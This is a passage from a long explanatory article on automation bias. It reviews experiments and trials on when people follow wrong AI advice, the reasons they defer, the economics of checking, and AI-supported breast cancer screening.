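It is less clear whether time pressure makes people defer more. In this experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the time limit and 74.6% without it. However, Shaw and Nave conclude from their pooled analysis that time pressure increased surrender, and the shares they report there imply that people under pressure followed wrong advice about 80% of the time.

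Payment and feedback together had a clearer effect, more than doubling the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed the chatbot's correct advice slightly more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they had not simply become suspicious of it. The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so its results can't separate their effects. Feedback would be harder to provide at work, where people often learn late or never whether a decision was right.

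Even with payment and feedback, participants did much worse with wrong advice (45.5%) than without AI (64.2%). This 19-point drop is larger than the 12-point drop in the unpaid group. Paid participants were better at the puzzles on their own, so there were more correct answers that wrong advice could change. The figures without AI are less precise in this experiment because each participant answered only one puzzle without it.

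### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Wrong advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants could decline to answer any of the six questions, which were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

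The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could ask for its answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the last. Some participants in the last three experiments earned $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
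|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The "I don't know" rate includes blank and meaningless responses. The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of the eight, but the rate with AI was never above 8%. The rate without AI was lowest in experiment 2, which also asked people how confident they were in each answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that this question may have encouraged people to guess.

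Among unpaid participants in experiment 3, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% without AI to 87% with it. Of this 47-point increase, 30 points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer and 17 from people who would otherwise have been right. The AI advice therefore filled gaps in people's knowledge and also replaced correct answers that they knew or could have guessed.

People also became much more confident. In experiment 2, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, although only 10% of their answers with AI were correct.

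Payment made people ask the AI somewhat less often. In experiment 3, they asked on 4.5 of the 6 questions when paid and on 5.3 when unpaid. Payment also raised accuracy in the groups with AI, but it stayed below the level without AI. Under the payment rule in experiment 3, participants lost an average of about 6 cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people answered "I don't know", but the results did not support this. Payment raised the rate of these answers by a few percentage points in most comparisons, with or without AI.

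The stakes were small, and a loan officer who is held responsible for a bad decision might behave differently. All the experiments also used the same six questions, so it is uncertain how well the figures apply to medical or financial questions.

### Deliberate errors and real ones

Both Shaw and Nave and Marcoccia and colleagues arranged for the AI to be wrong. Their experiments show what people do when an AI system errs, but not how often systems err. The share of decisions in which a person follows wrong advice is

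(1 − *a*)*o*,

the share of advice that is wrong multiplied by the rate at which the person accepts it. If she accepts 80% of wrong advice, a system that is wrong half the time will mislead her in 40 of 100 decisions. A system that is wrong 2% of the time will mislead her in fewer than 2.

This calculation assumes that she accepts wrong advice at the same rate no matter how often the system is wrong. If errors are rare, she might check less, or she might notice an error because it stands out. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

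The researchers argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, since whether trust is sensible depends on what a person knows about the source at the time. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. When the researchers tested three leading commercial models on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the other five, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a good answer.

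The participants also had only their own memory of the films to check the AI against. Their behaviour is weaker evidence of automation bias than that of Skitka's participants, who had accurate gauges on the same screen as the wrong instructions.

### Aversion and appreciation

Other research finds that people are too reluctant to follow algorithms. Shaw and Nave cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. The veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor reacted similarly when it dropped its diagnostic formula. But Shaw and Nave also cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks, a preference known as algorithm appreciation.

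The two findings are compatible, because people can start out preferring an algorithm and lose that preference when they see it fail. This would also fit the chatbot experiments, where people kept following wrong advice when nobody told them it was wrong, but rejected it more often when they got feedback on every answer. Loan officers have little reason to turn against even poor software if their bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

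People can also underuse advice without having seen it fail dramatically. The University of Milano-Bicocca paper *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers and used it less than they could have. Marcoccia and colleagues also summarise earlier research on advice in general, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's.

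Results differ on whether people defer to AI more than to other people. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it, even when it conflicted with the available context and their own assessment. Participants often harmed third parties as well as themselves. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less influence.

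Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found no significant difference in how often people agreed with predictions labelled as AI and predictions labelled as human. They showed 295 participants 80 faces, half of them photographs of real people and half computer-generated, and asked which were real. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from humans, and half of the predictions were correct. On average, participants who saw AI predictions agreed with 30.5 of the 40 correct ones and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones. For predictions labelled as human, the figures were 30.2 and 16.7.

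Participants agreed with 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions (45%), but many would have given the same wrong answers anyway. In an earlier study without guidance, people were right about 67% of the time. At that accuracy, people who ignored the predictions would agree with about 27 of the 40 correct ones and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. The AI predictions therefore seem to have changed the answers for only about 4 or 5 faces in each group of 40. This effect is much weaker than in the chatbot experiments, perhaps because participants could judge the faces for themselves.

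People agreed with the guidance more often when it was correct, and Pearson and colleagues conclude that they used it strategically. Another possible explanation is that people could often see the right answer themselves, because wrong predictions moved their answers away from unaided judgement at least as much as correct ones did. Overall accuracy with guidance was 66%, no better than without it. The comparison with unaided judgement is approximate because that baseline comes from different participants.

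Averages can also hide differences between people. Pearson and colleagues found that, among participants who saw AI predictions, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Among participants who saw human predictions, trust in humans was not linked to performance in this way. The finding is a correlation from a single task, but an organisation that lets its keenest staff use a new system first could be choosing the people least likely to notice its errors.

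### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

The third loan officer in the opening example did better with the system than alone, but worse than the system did alone. Experiments that compare people and AI show the same pattern on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

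The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine tasks with different scales. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, people with AI were ahead by 0.19, but this gain was not statistically significant.

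The most important factor was who did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns with the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
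|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred. On the reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review improves accuracy most on tasks that people already do well without the AI.

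The result for hotel reviews also shows that over-reliance is only part of the problem. Someone who follows every piece of advice is as accurate as the system, so people with the final say do worse than the AI only if they reject correct advice more often than they correct wrong advice. People made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. Where the AI was better than the person, simply telling people to be more sceptical could therefore make their decisions worse.

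Comparing a combination of person and system with whichever scored better alone slightly understates how well the combination does. Suppose both are truly 70% accurate, but by chance one scores 72% in an experiment and the other 68%. The combination then has to beat 72% rather than 70%. This could exaggerate small shortfalls, but it is unlikely to explain large ones such as 0.54. The comparison is also less useful in practice if an organisation does not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better, or if the law does not allow it to use the software alone. In the second case, the relevant figure is the improvement over people alone.

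Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, such as chatbots, and drew on almost entirely different studies, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but these studies also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

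AI agents searched for studies, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and warn that the agents could have missed studies or misread results. The results also vary widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can be used to judge whether AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone.

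## Why do people defer to a system they could check?

People defer because they are busy, checking takes effort, they trust the system too much, or they misjudge how informative its output is. Deferring can also be reasonable, since checking takes time and most advice may be correct. Experiments that count errors often can't separate these causes. For example, IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* points out that Marcoccia and colleagues did not establish why people with AI advice stopped saying "I don't know".

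### Six explanations

The main explanations differ in what they say would reduce over-reliance.

| Explanation | What the person does | What should help if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Divided attention | Is busy with another task and doesn't look | Fewer tasks at once |
| Mental shortcut | Could look, but uses the output instead of looking | Easier checks, or more at stake |
| Misplaced trust | Sees contrary evidence and follows the system anyway | Experience of the system's failures |
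| Anchoring | Starts from the system's number and adjusts it too little | Giving an answer before seeing the output |
| Base-rate neglect | Doesn't ask how many such alerts are false | Learning how often alerts are false |
| Correlation neglect | Counts evidence twice when the system used it too | Knowing what the system's output is based on |

Early research on automation bias focused on divided attention. According to Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, researchers used a theorem from signal processing to calculate how often an operator should look at an instrument. If a gauge can rise and fall once a minute, the theorem requires more than two looks a minute, which is hard for someone who is also flying an aircraft.

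However, people also over-rely on automation when they have only one task. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks such as looking for cancer on a scan. It also summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who list workload and time limits among the influences on automation bias but attribute the bias itself to overtrust.

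The shortcut and trust explanations differ on whether people look at the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when someone follows a system without consulting the evidence against it, and strong automation bias when someone follows it despite having seen that evidence. For example, a loan officer shows weak bias by accepting the label "unemployed" without opening the applicant's payslip, and strong bias by accepting it after reading the payslip and seeing that the applicant has a job.

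There is evidence that people check less when a system advises them, and that they sometimes follow its advice against their own judgement. In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. They made more errors when the system's advice was wrong, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. In a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, some participants had judged that another player was very likely to refuse to cooperate. Of these, 6% of those without advice cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those whom an AI advised to cooperate. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

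Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 estimates with AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved 29 estimates and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But an expert who sensibly follows a better adviser will still lose some correct answers, so a single bad switch doesn't show that she trusted the AI too much. The totals are better evidence, and they suggest that the experts gained nothing by switching, although a difference as small as 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

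Whether people defer out of trust or to avoid effort may depend on how hard it is to check the system. In a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, people who believed that computers make better decisions were only slightly more likely to follow wrong instructions. In the team's earlier work, where all the relevant information was easy to see, this belief strongly predicted compliance. Checking takes little effort when the evidence is on the same screen, so compliance depends mostly on trust. But many people who have to search for the evidence stop before they can compare it with the system's instructions.

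Trust in a system also depends on confidence in one's own answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI, which the researchers had set above or below each participant's prediction. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those who were unsure moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those who were confident. These participants deferred mainly where their own judgement was weakest, which is a sensible way to use advice from an unknown source.

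Anchoring predicts that a 12% default risk on the screen will pull an officer's estimate towards 12%, whether the number comes from software, a colleague or a typing error. It doesn't explain the result of the trust game, where participants had already formed their own view and only the advice labelled as AI had a significant effect. Anchoring could still matter when an officer opens a file and sees the score first.

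### Ignoring how often alerts are false

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that over-reliance is often a form of base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge a case by the evidence in front of one and ignore how common the outcome is. Let *p* be the share of cases that have the problem, *r* the share of those that the system flags, and *f* the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives

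chance that a flagged case has the problem = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose 1% of the bank statements that applicants submit are forged, and software flags 90% of forged statements and 5% of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 statements, it flags 90 of the 100 forgeries and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are correct. An officer who thinks "the software catches 90% of forgeries, so this is probably a forgery" will wrongly accuse many honest applicants.

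Base-rate neglect can explain why people act on false alerts, but not why they miss problems that a system failed to flag. In the same figures, only 10 of the 9,415 statements without an alert are forged, so someone who ignored how rare forgery is would worry too much about the unflagged statements. The paper also only proposes the idea and does not test it in an experiment.

People often have no way of learning how reliable a system is. *Max-Planck-Institut*, an article on the German site wissen.de, describes a reanalysis of 74 studies of people working with AI, only 10 of which gave participants feedback. Teaching people about a system's weaknesses helps only some of them. MIT's *David Sontag research* describes a 2022 experiment in which half of the trained participants formed an accurate picture of where the AI was reliable. Even they were right only 63% of the time, because they didn't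 always follow the rules they had learned.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People may treat a system's agreement with them as independent confirmation even when both relied on the same facts. Researchers call this correlation neglect.

Suppose a loan officer starts with even odds that an applicant will repay. A good payslip makes repayment four times as likely as default, so the odds become 4 to 1. She then calls the employer and learns that the job may end soon, which divides the odds by eight, to 1 to 2. If the loan requires better than even odds, she should refuse it. But her software, which has read only the payslip, reports an 80% chance of repayment. If she treats this as new evidence, she counts the payslip twice, multiplies the odds by four again to get 2 to 1, and approves the loan. The software's 80% was correct given the payslip alone.

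Extra information never leaves an ideal reasoner worse off, because she can ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can leave someone worse off if they count shared evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same MIT group, turns this idea into a model that can be fitted to data.

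In their model, the person and the AI each have a number of equally informative clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and trust β is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. A person who ignores overlap completely adds up the evidence as

her own evidence + β × the AI's evidence.

The AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI has few enough clues relative to hers. If she trusts the AI fully, this happens only if she already has more than half of its clues. Trusting it less protects her because she gives less weight to the duplicated evidence.

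Suppose an officer has 20 clues and is right 76.0% of the time alone. The software has 10 clues, nine of which she already has. According to the model, she would be right 76.6% of the time if she used the software perfectly, but only 75.3% if she treated all its clues as new. The model's formulas imply that a person who gives the AI no more than full weight loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone.

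An experiment with radiologists provides some direct evidence of double-counting. The economist Alex Moehring, interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), describes how more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool to read chest X-rays. The tool was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but on average it did not improve their assessments. Their accuracy rose when its predictions were confident and fell when its predictions were uncertain. Moehring's explanation is that they acted as if its reading were independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. They also gave the tool too little weight overall.

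Kong and colleagues then fitted their model to data from an online study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. People gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect. The estimated overlap was about 20% in maths, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At the measured level of trust, the AI could do harm only if the overlap exceeded about 86%.

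The main problem in these data was under-reliance, although an AI that repeats a person's own thinking could in theory be "just an echo chamber", as MIT warned in its November 2026 announcement (republished as Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*). When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it about 92% of the time would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, probably because people could read its answers and spot some of the bad ones.

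### When a check is worth its cost

Even someone free of all these biases would leave some advice unchecked. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an uncaught error costs €10,000, a check catches half of all errors and each check costs €20. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, a check prevents an average loss of €50 and is worth doing. If the system is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, it prevents an average loss of €10, and a sensible officer will skip it. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.4%.

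At an error rate of 0.2%, a million unchecked decisions contain 2,000 errors, which cost €20 million. Checking every decision would cost another €20 million and catch 1,000 of the errors, saving €10 million. So an organisation can correctly calculate that checking would lose money and still harm 2,000 people, and an investigator who later reads one of their files will find an error that a check might have caught.

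People can usually check some cases and not others. Suppose the system is wrong on 1.1% of cases from self-employed applicants, who make up a tenth of the total, and on 0.1% of the rest. The average error rate is still 0.2%. Checking only the self-employed applicants' cases would cost €2 million, catch 550 errors and save €5.5 million.

The formula leaves out the mistakes a reviewer can introduce. Suppose she also overturns 0.5% of the correct answers, and each of these mistakes also costs €10,000. At an error rate of 1%, she then prevents an average loss of €50 per case but causes one of €49.50, so a check that costs €20 saves only 50 cents.

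The calculation also depends on an error rate that people may not know. If people don't check because the rate was 0.2% last year, they won't notice if it rises to 1%. A few random checks can therefore be worthwhile even when they catch almost no errors, because they show whether it is still safe to skip the rest.

### When someone else bears the loss

A person who decides whether to check will often count only her own costs. If she or her employer bears a share *s* of the loss, checking pays for them only if

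*s* × *e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the system that is wrong in 1% of cases wrongly refuses a loan, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant €8,000 and the bank €2,000. A €20 check is then worth only €10 to the bank, so the bank will skip it, even though it would be worth €50 to the bank and the applicant together. An officer who bears none of the loss but has to stay late to do the check has even less reason to do it. This account fits the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which payments and penalties reduced deference. But they did not end it, so the expense and effort of checking are not the whole explanation.

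Organisations often decide how much time people have to check a system's recommendations. If a bank expects an officer to complete 60 files in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each one. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can't check every file however careful she is, and training her to be less biased would not give her more time. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, because the person had no practical access to the contrary evidence.

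Blame can have a similar effect. Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability *q* that the system is wrong. Let *B* be the blame she gets for overruling it when it was right, and *b* the blame for following it when it was wrong. If she wants to avoid blame, she will overrule it only when *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*, which means when

*q* > *B*/(*B* + *b*).

An officer can be blamed for wrongly overriding the system or for wrongly following it. If both mistakes bring equal blame and she wants to minimize it, she overrides the system when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, she needs to be more than 80% sure the system is wrong. An employer who requires a written justification for every override, and none for agreement, pushes officers to defer without telling them to.

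Some professionals defer to a system because they fear the consequences of departing from it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS particularly reliable, but still preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. They also describe doctors who fear being marked as overprescribers, and even losing their licences, if they depart from NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs such as opioids. These people don't overtrust the software, so showing them its mistakes would change little unless their employers and regulators also changed whom they blame.

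### Why many users make the same mistake

When many people use one system, they receive the same wrong answer on the same cases. This can happen even if the system makes each of them more accurate.

Suppose a creditworthy woman applies to five banks. Without software, each bank's officer wrongly refuses such applicants 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse her is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now all five banks buy the same software. It is wrong about 5% of creditworthy applicants, and each officer follows its wrong advice 80% of the time and always follows its correct advice. Each officer's error rate falls from 10% to 4%. But the chance that all five refuse her is now

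0.05 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 1.6%,

or about 1 in 61. Every bank can truthfully report that its decisions have improved, while far more people find that nobody will lend to them.

The contrast is exaggerated, because officers with similar training make some of the same mistakes without software. Shared errors also have the advantage that the supplier can correct a fault for everyone once somebody discovers it. But users are less likely to discover it by comparing their conclusions. If an officer asks a colleague for a second opinion and he has read the same score, she learns little from his agreement. If she treats it as independent confirmation, she repeats the mistake of correlation neglect. Language models may give different users different answers, which reduces this problem except when a bias appears in every run.

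### What is wrong with deferring, apart from the errors?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias would be troubling even if it didn't affect accuracy. They consider the weak form a kind of negligence when the stakes are high, because the person failed to look at evidence she should have checked. Their main concern is the strong form, in which she treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than her own even though she has seen evidence against it. They accept that deference can be rational when a system is reliably better and people can't verify its output in a reasonable time.

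One of Jovchevski and colleagues' arguments concerns autonomy, meaning that a person acts on beliefs she has formed and can revise for herself. A radiologist might see a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient who smokes and be confident that it needs investigation, but discharge the patient because the software labels it benign. He would then be acting against his own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that this argument doesn't cover someone who is unsure and trusts the system more than herself. They argue that her trust should at least respond to repeated errors, and that if it never does, she may have lost the ability to revise it. They add that organisations can weaken people's sense that they are legitimate decision-makers by treating the system's answer as the default that a human has to argue against.

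The other argument concerns what professionals owe to the people they decide about. Organisations keep a person in serious decisions partly so that somebody considers the reasons that apply to each case. An official who says "there was evidence against the output, but the system is usually right" has replaced those reasons with a reason for trusting the system. Jovchevski and colleagues consider that reason insufficient on its own, and they find relying on it even more troubling than the same error by a system openly given the authority to decide.

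Following a recommendation that conflicts with one's own judgement can be rational, and people often do this when they defer to experts. A junior doctor who reads a scan one way may accept a senior colleague's different reading without being able to say where she went wrong, and few people would call her irrational. Suppose a loan officer is right 70% of the time, a system is right 90% of the time, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent. In 100 cases, they will disagree on 34 on average, and the system will be right in 27 of those. If the loan officer knows these figures, the disagreement is evidence that she has made a mistake. She can think that the file points to approval, conclude that refusal is probably correct and follow the system without contradicting herself.

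The result changes when she has a specific reason to doubt the system. In another of their examples, a loan officer knows the software learned from data with too few gig workers, and the applicant is a gig worker. If the software is right about gig workers only half the time and the officer is still right 70% of the time, they will disagree on 50 of 100 cases, and she will be right in 35 of those 50. Deferring to the software because of its good general record would be a mistake here. The autonomy argument is therefore convincing when someone ignores a reason to think the system is unreliable in this case, but much weaker when all she has is a different opinion.

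The argument about duty also needs to distinguish estimating a fact from justifying a decision. Doctors act on blood tests that they could not perform themselves, and "this test is reliable for patients like you" is a good answer to a patient who asks why. The doctor still exercises judgement by deciding whether the test applies. But a person refused a loan, a benefit or bail can reasonably ask for more than the system's accuracy rate. She may want to know which facts counted against her, so that she can dispute them, and why those facts should matter. She can usually ask a human expert such questions and hold the expert responsible for the answers. An official who only passes on a score can't answer her questions, even if the score is right, and his signature gives her the false impression that somebody has considered her case.

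## Does AI advice make doctors more accurate or more dependent?

AI advice can make doctors more accurate and more dependent at the same time. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found 29% more breast cancers while doing far less scan reading. But in smaller experiments doctors often followed wrong AI advice, and in one Polish study doctors who had got used to working with AI found fewer growths without it than they had before.

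### How AI sorted the mammograms

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

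In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists turned these marks on only after reading the scan without them. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

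Early results from Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), show why this sorting saves work. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, radiologists found 208 cancers in the 2,875 women with a score of 10, or about 1 in 14. They found only 6 in the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, or about 1 in 5,000.

The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Suppose a shadow is ten times as common in scans with cancer as in scans without it. If 1 in 14 women has cancer, a woman with the shadow has a 43% chance of cancer. If 1 in 5,000 has cancer, her chance is 0.2%. A radiologist can therefore reasonably react differently to the same shadow depending on the score. But if the software had already raised the score because of that shadow, the radiologist would be counting the same evidence twice.

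The table combines Hernström and colleagues' results with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
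|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 76 more cancers with almost no more false alarms.

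The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial met its target of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. This percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 338 cancers found at screening and interval cancers unchanged at 93, it would be 78.4%.

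Altogether, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly identical. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance. Others would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early would be useful. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about this last possibility. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

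MASAI also can't show how often radiologists over-relied on the software, because the researchers compared two whole screening procedures, not each radiologist's judgement before and after seeing the AI's output. Radiologists did not simply obey the software, though, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group. Lång and colleagues took the steady rate of false alarms as a sign that automation bias had done no harm, but that rate reflects only commission errors. Omission errors, such as hurrying over a scan with a low score, would add to the interval cancers. These did not clearly rise, which suggests that any omission errors did not outweigh the benefits.

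Cancer detection increased by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the software and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues had warned that good results could also lead to over-reliance over time.

### Wrong ratings and missing marks

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when software is wrong in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment described in Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 supplied ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

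| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was correct | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but when the AI was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

The drops in the table overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the scores in the middle column include help from correct AI ratings. The researchers did not measure how the radiologists did without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on 60% of scans by themselves, wrong AI ratings lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points, not the 60 shown in the table. A radiologist's wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since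 one who confuses "normal" with "benign" will send the woman home either way.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

In another study, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% alone and only 39% with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them. This supports the attention explanation of automation bias, because the readers had less chance to see the evidence. The size of the drop is very uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its test set deliberately included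 many AI errors.

### How the trial and the experiments can both be right

AI can improve the average result and still make people do worse on the cases it gets wrong, as the aid did in Skitka's flight simulator. Screening trials measure the average result, while reader studies with planted errors measure how people do when the AI is wrong.

Suppose 1,000 women each have a cancer visible on a scan, and the AI marks 900 of these cancers. Without AI, radiologists find 74% of the 900 and, as in the eye-tracking study, 71% of the 100 the AI would miss. With AI, they find 85% of the 900 and 39% of the 100.

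| | Found without AI | Found with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers the AI marks | 666 | 765 | +99 |
| 100 cancers the AI misses | 71 | 39 | −32 |
| All 1,000 | 737 | 804 | +67 |

These figures are invented, except for the 71% and 39%, but the totals are close to the percentages in MASAI. A trial would show only the gain of 67. It could not show which 32 women had cancers that a radiologist would have found without AI, because nobody reads their scans both with and without it.

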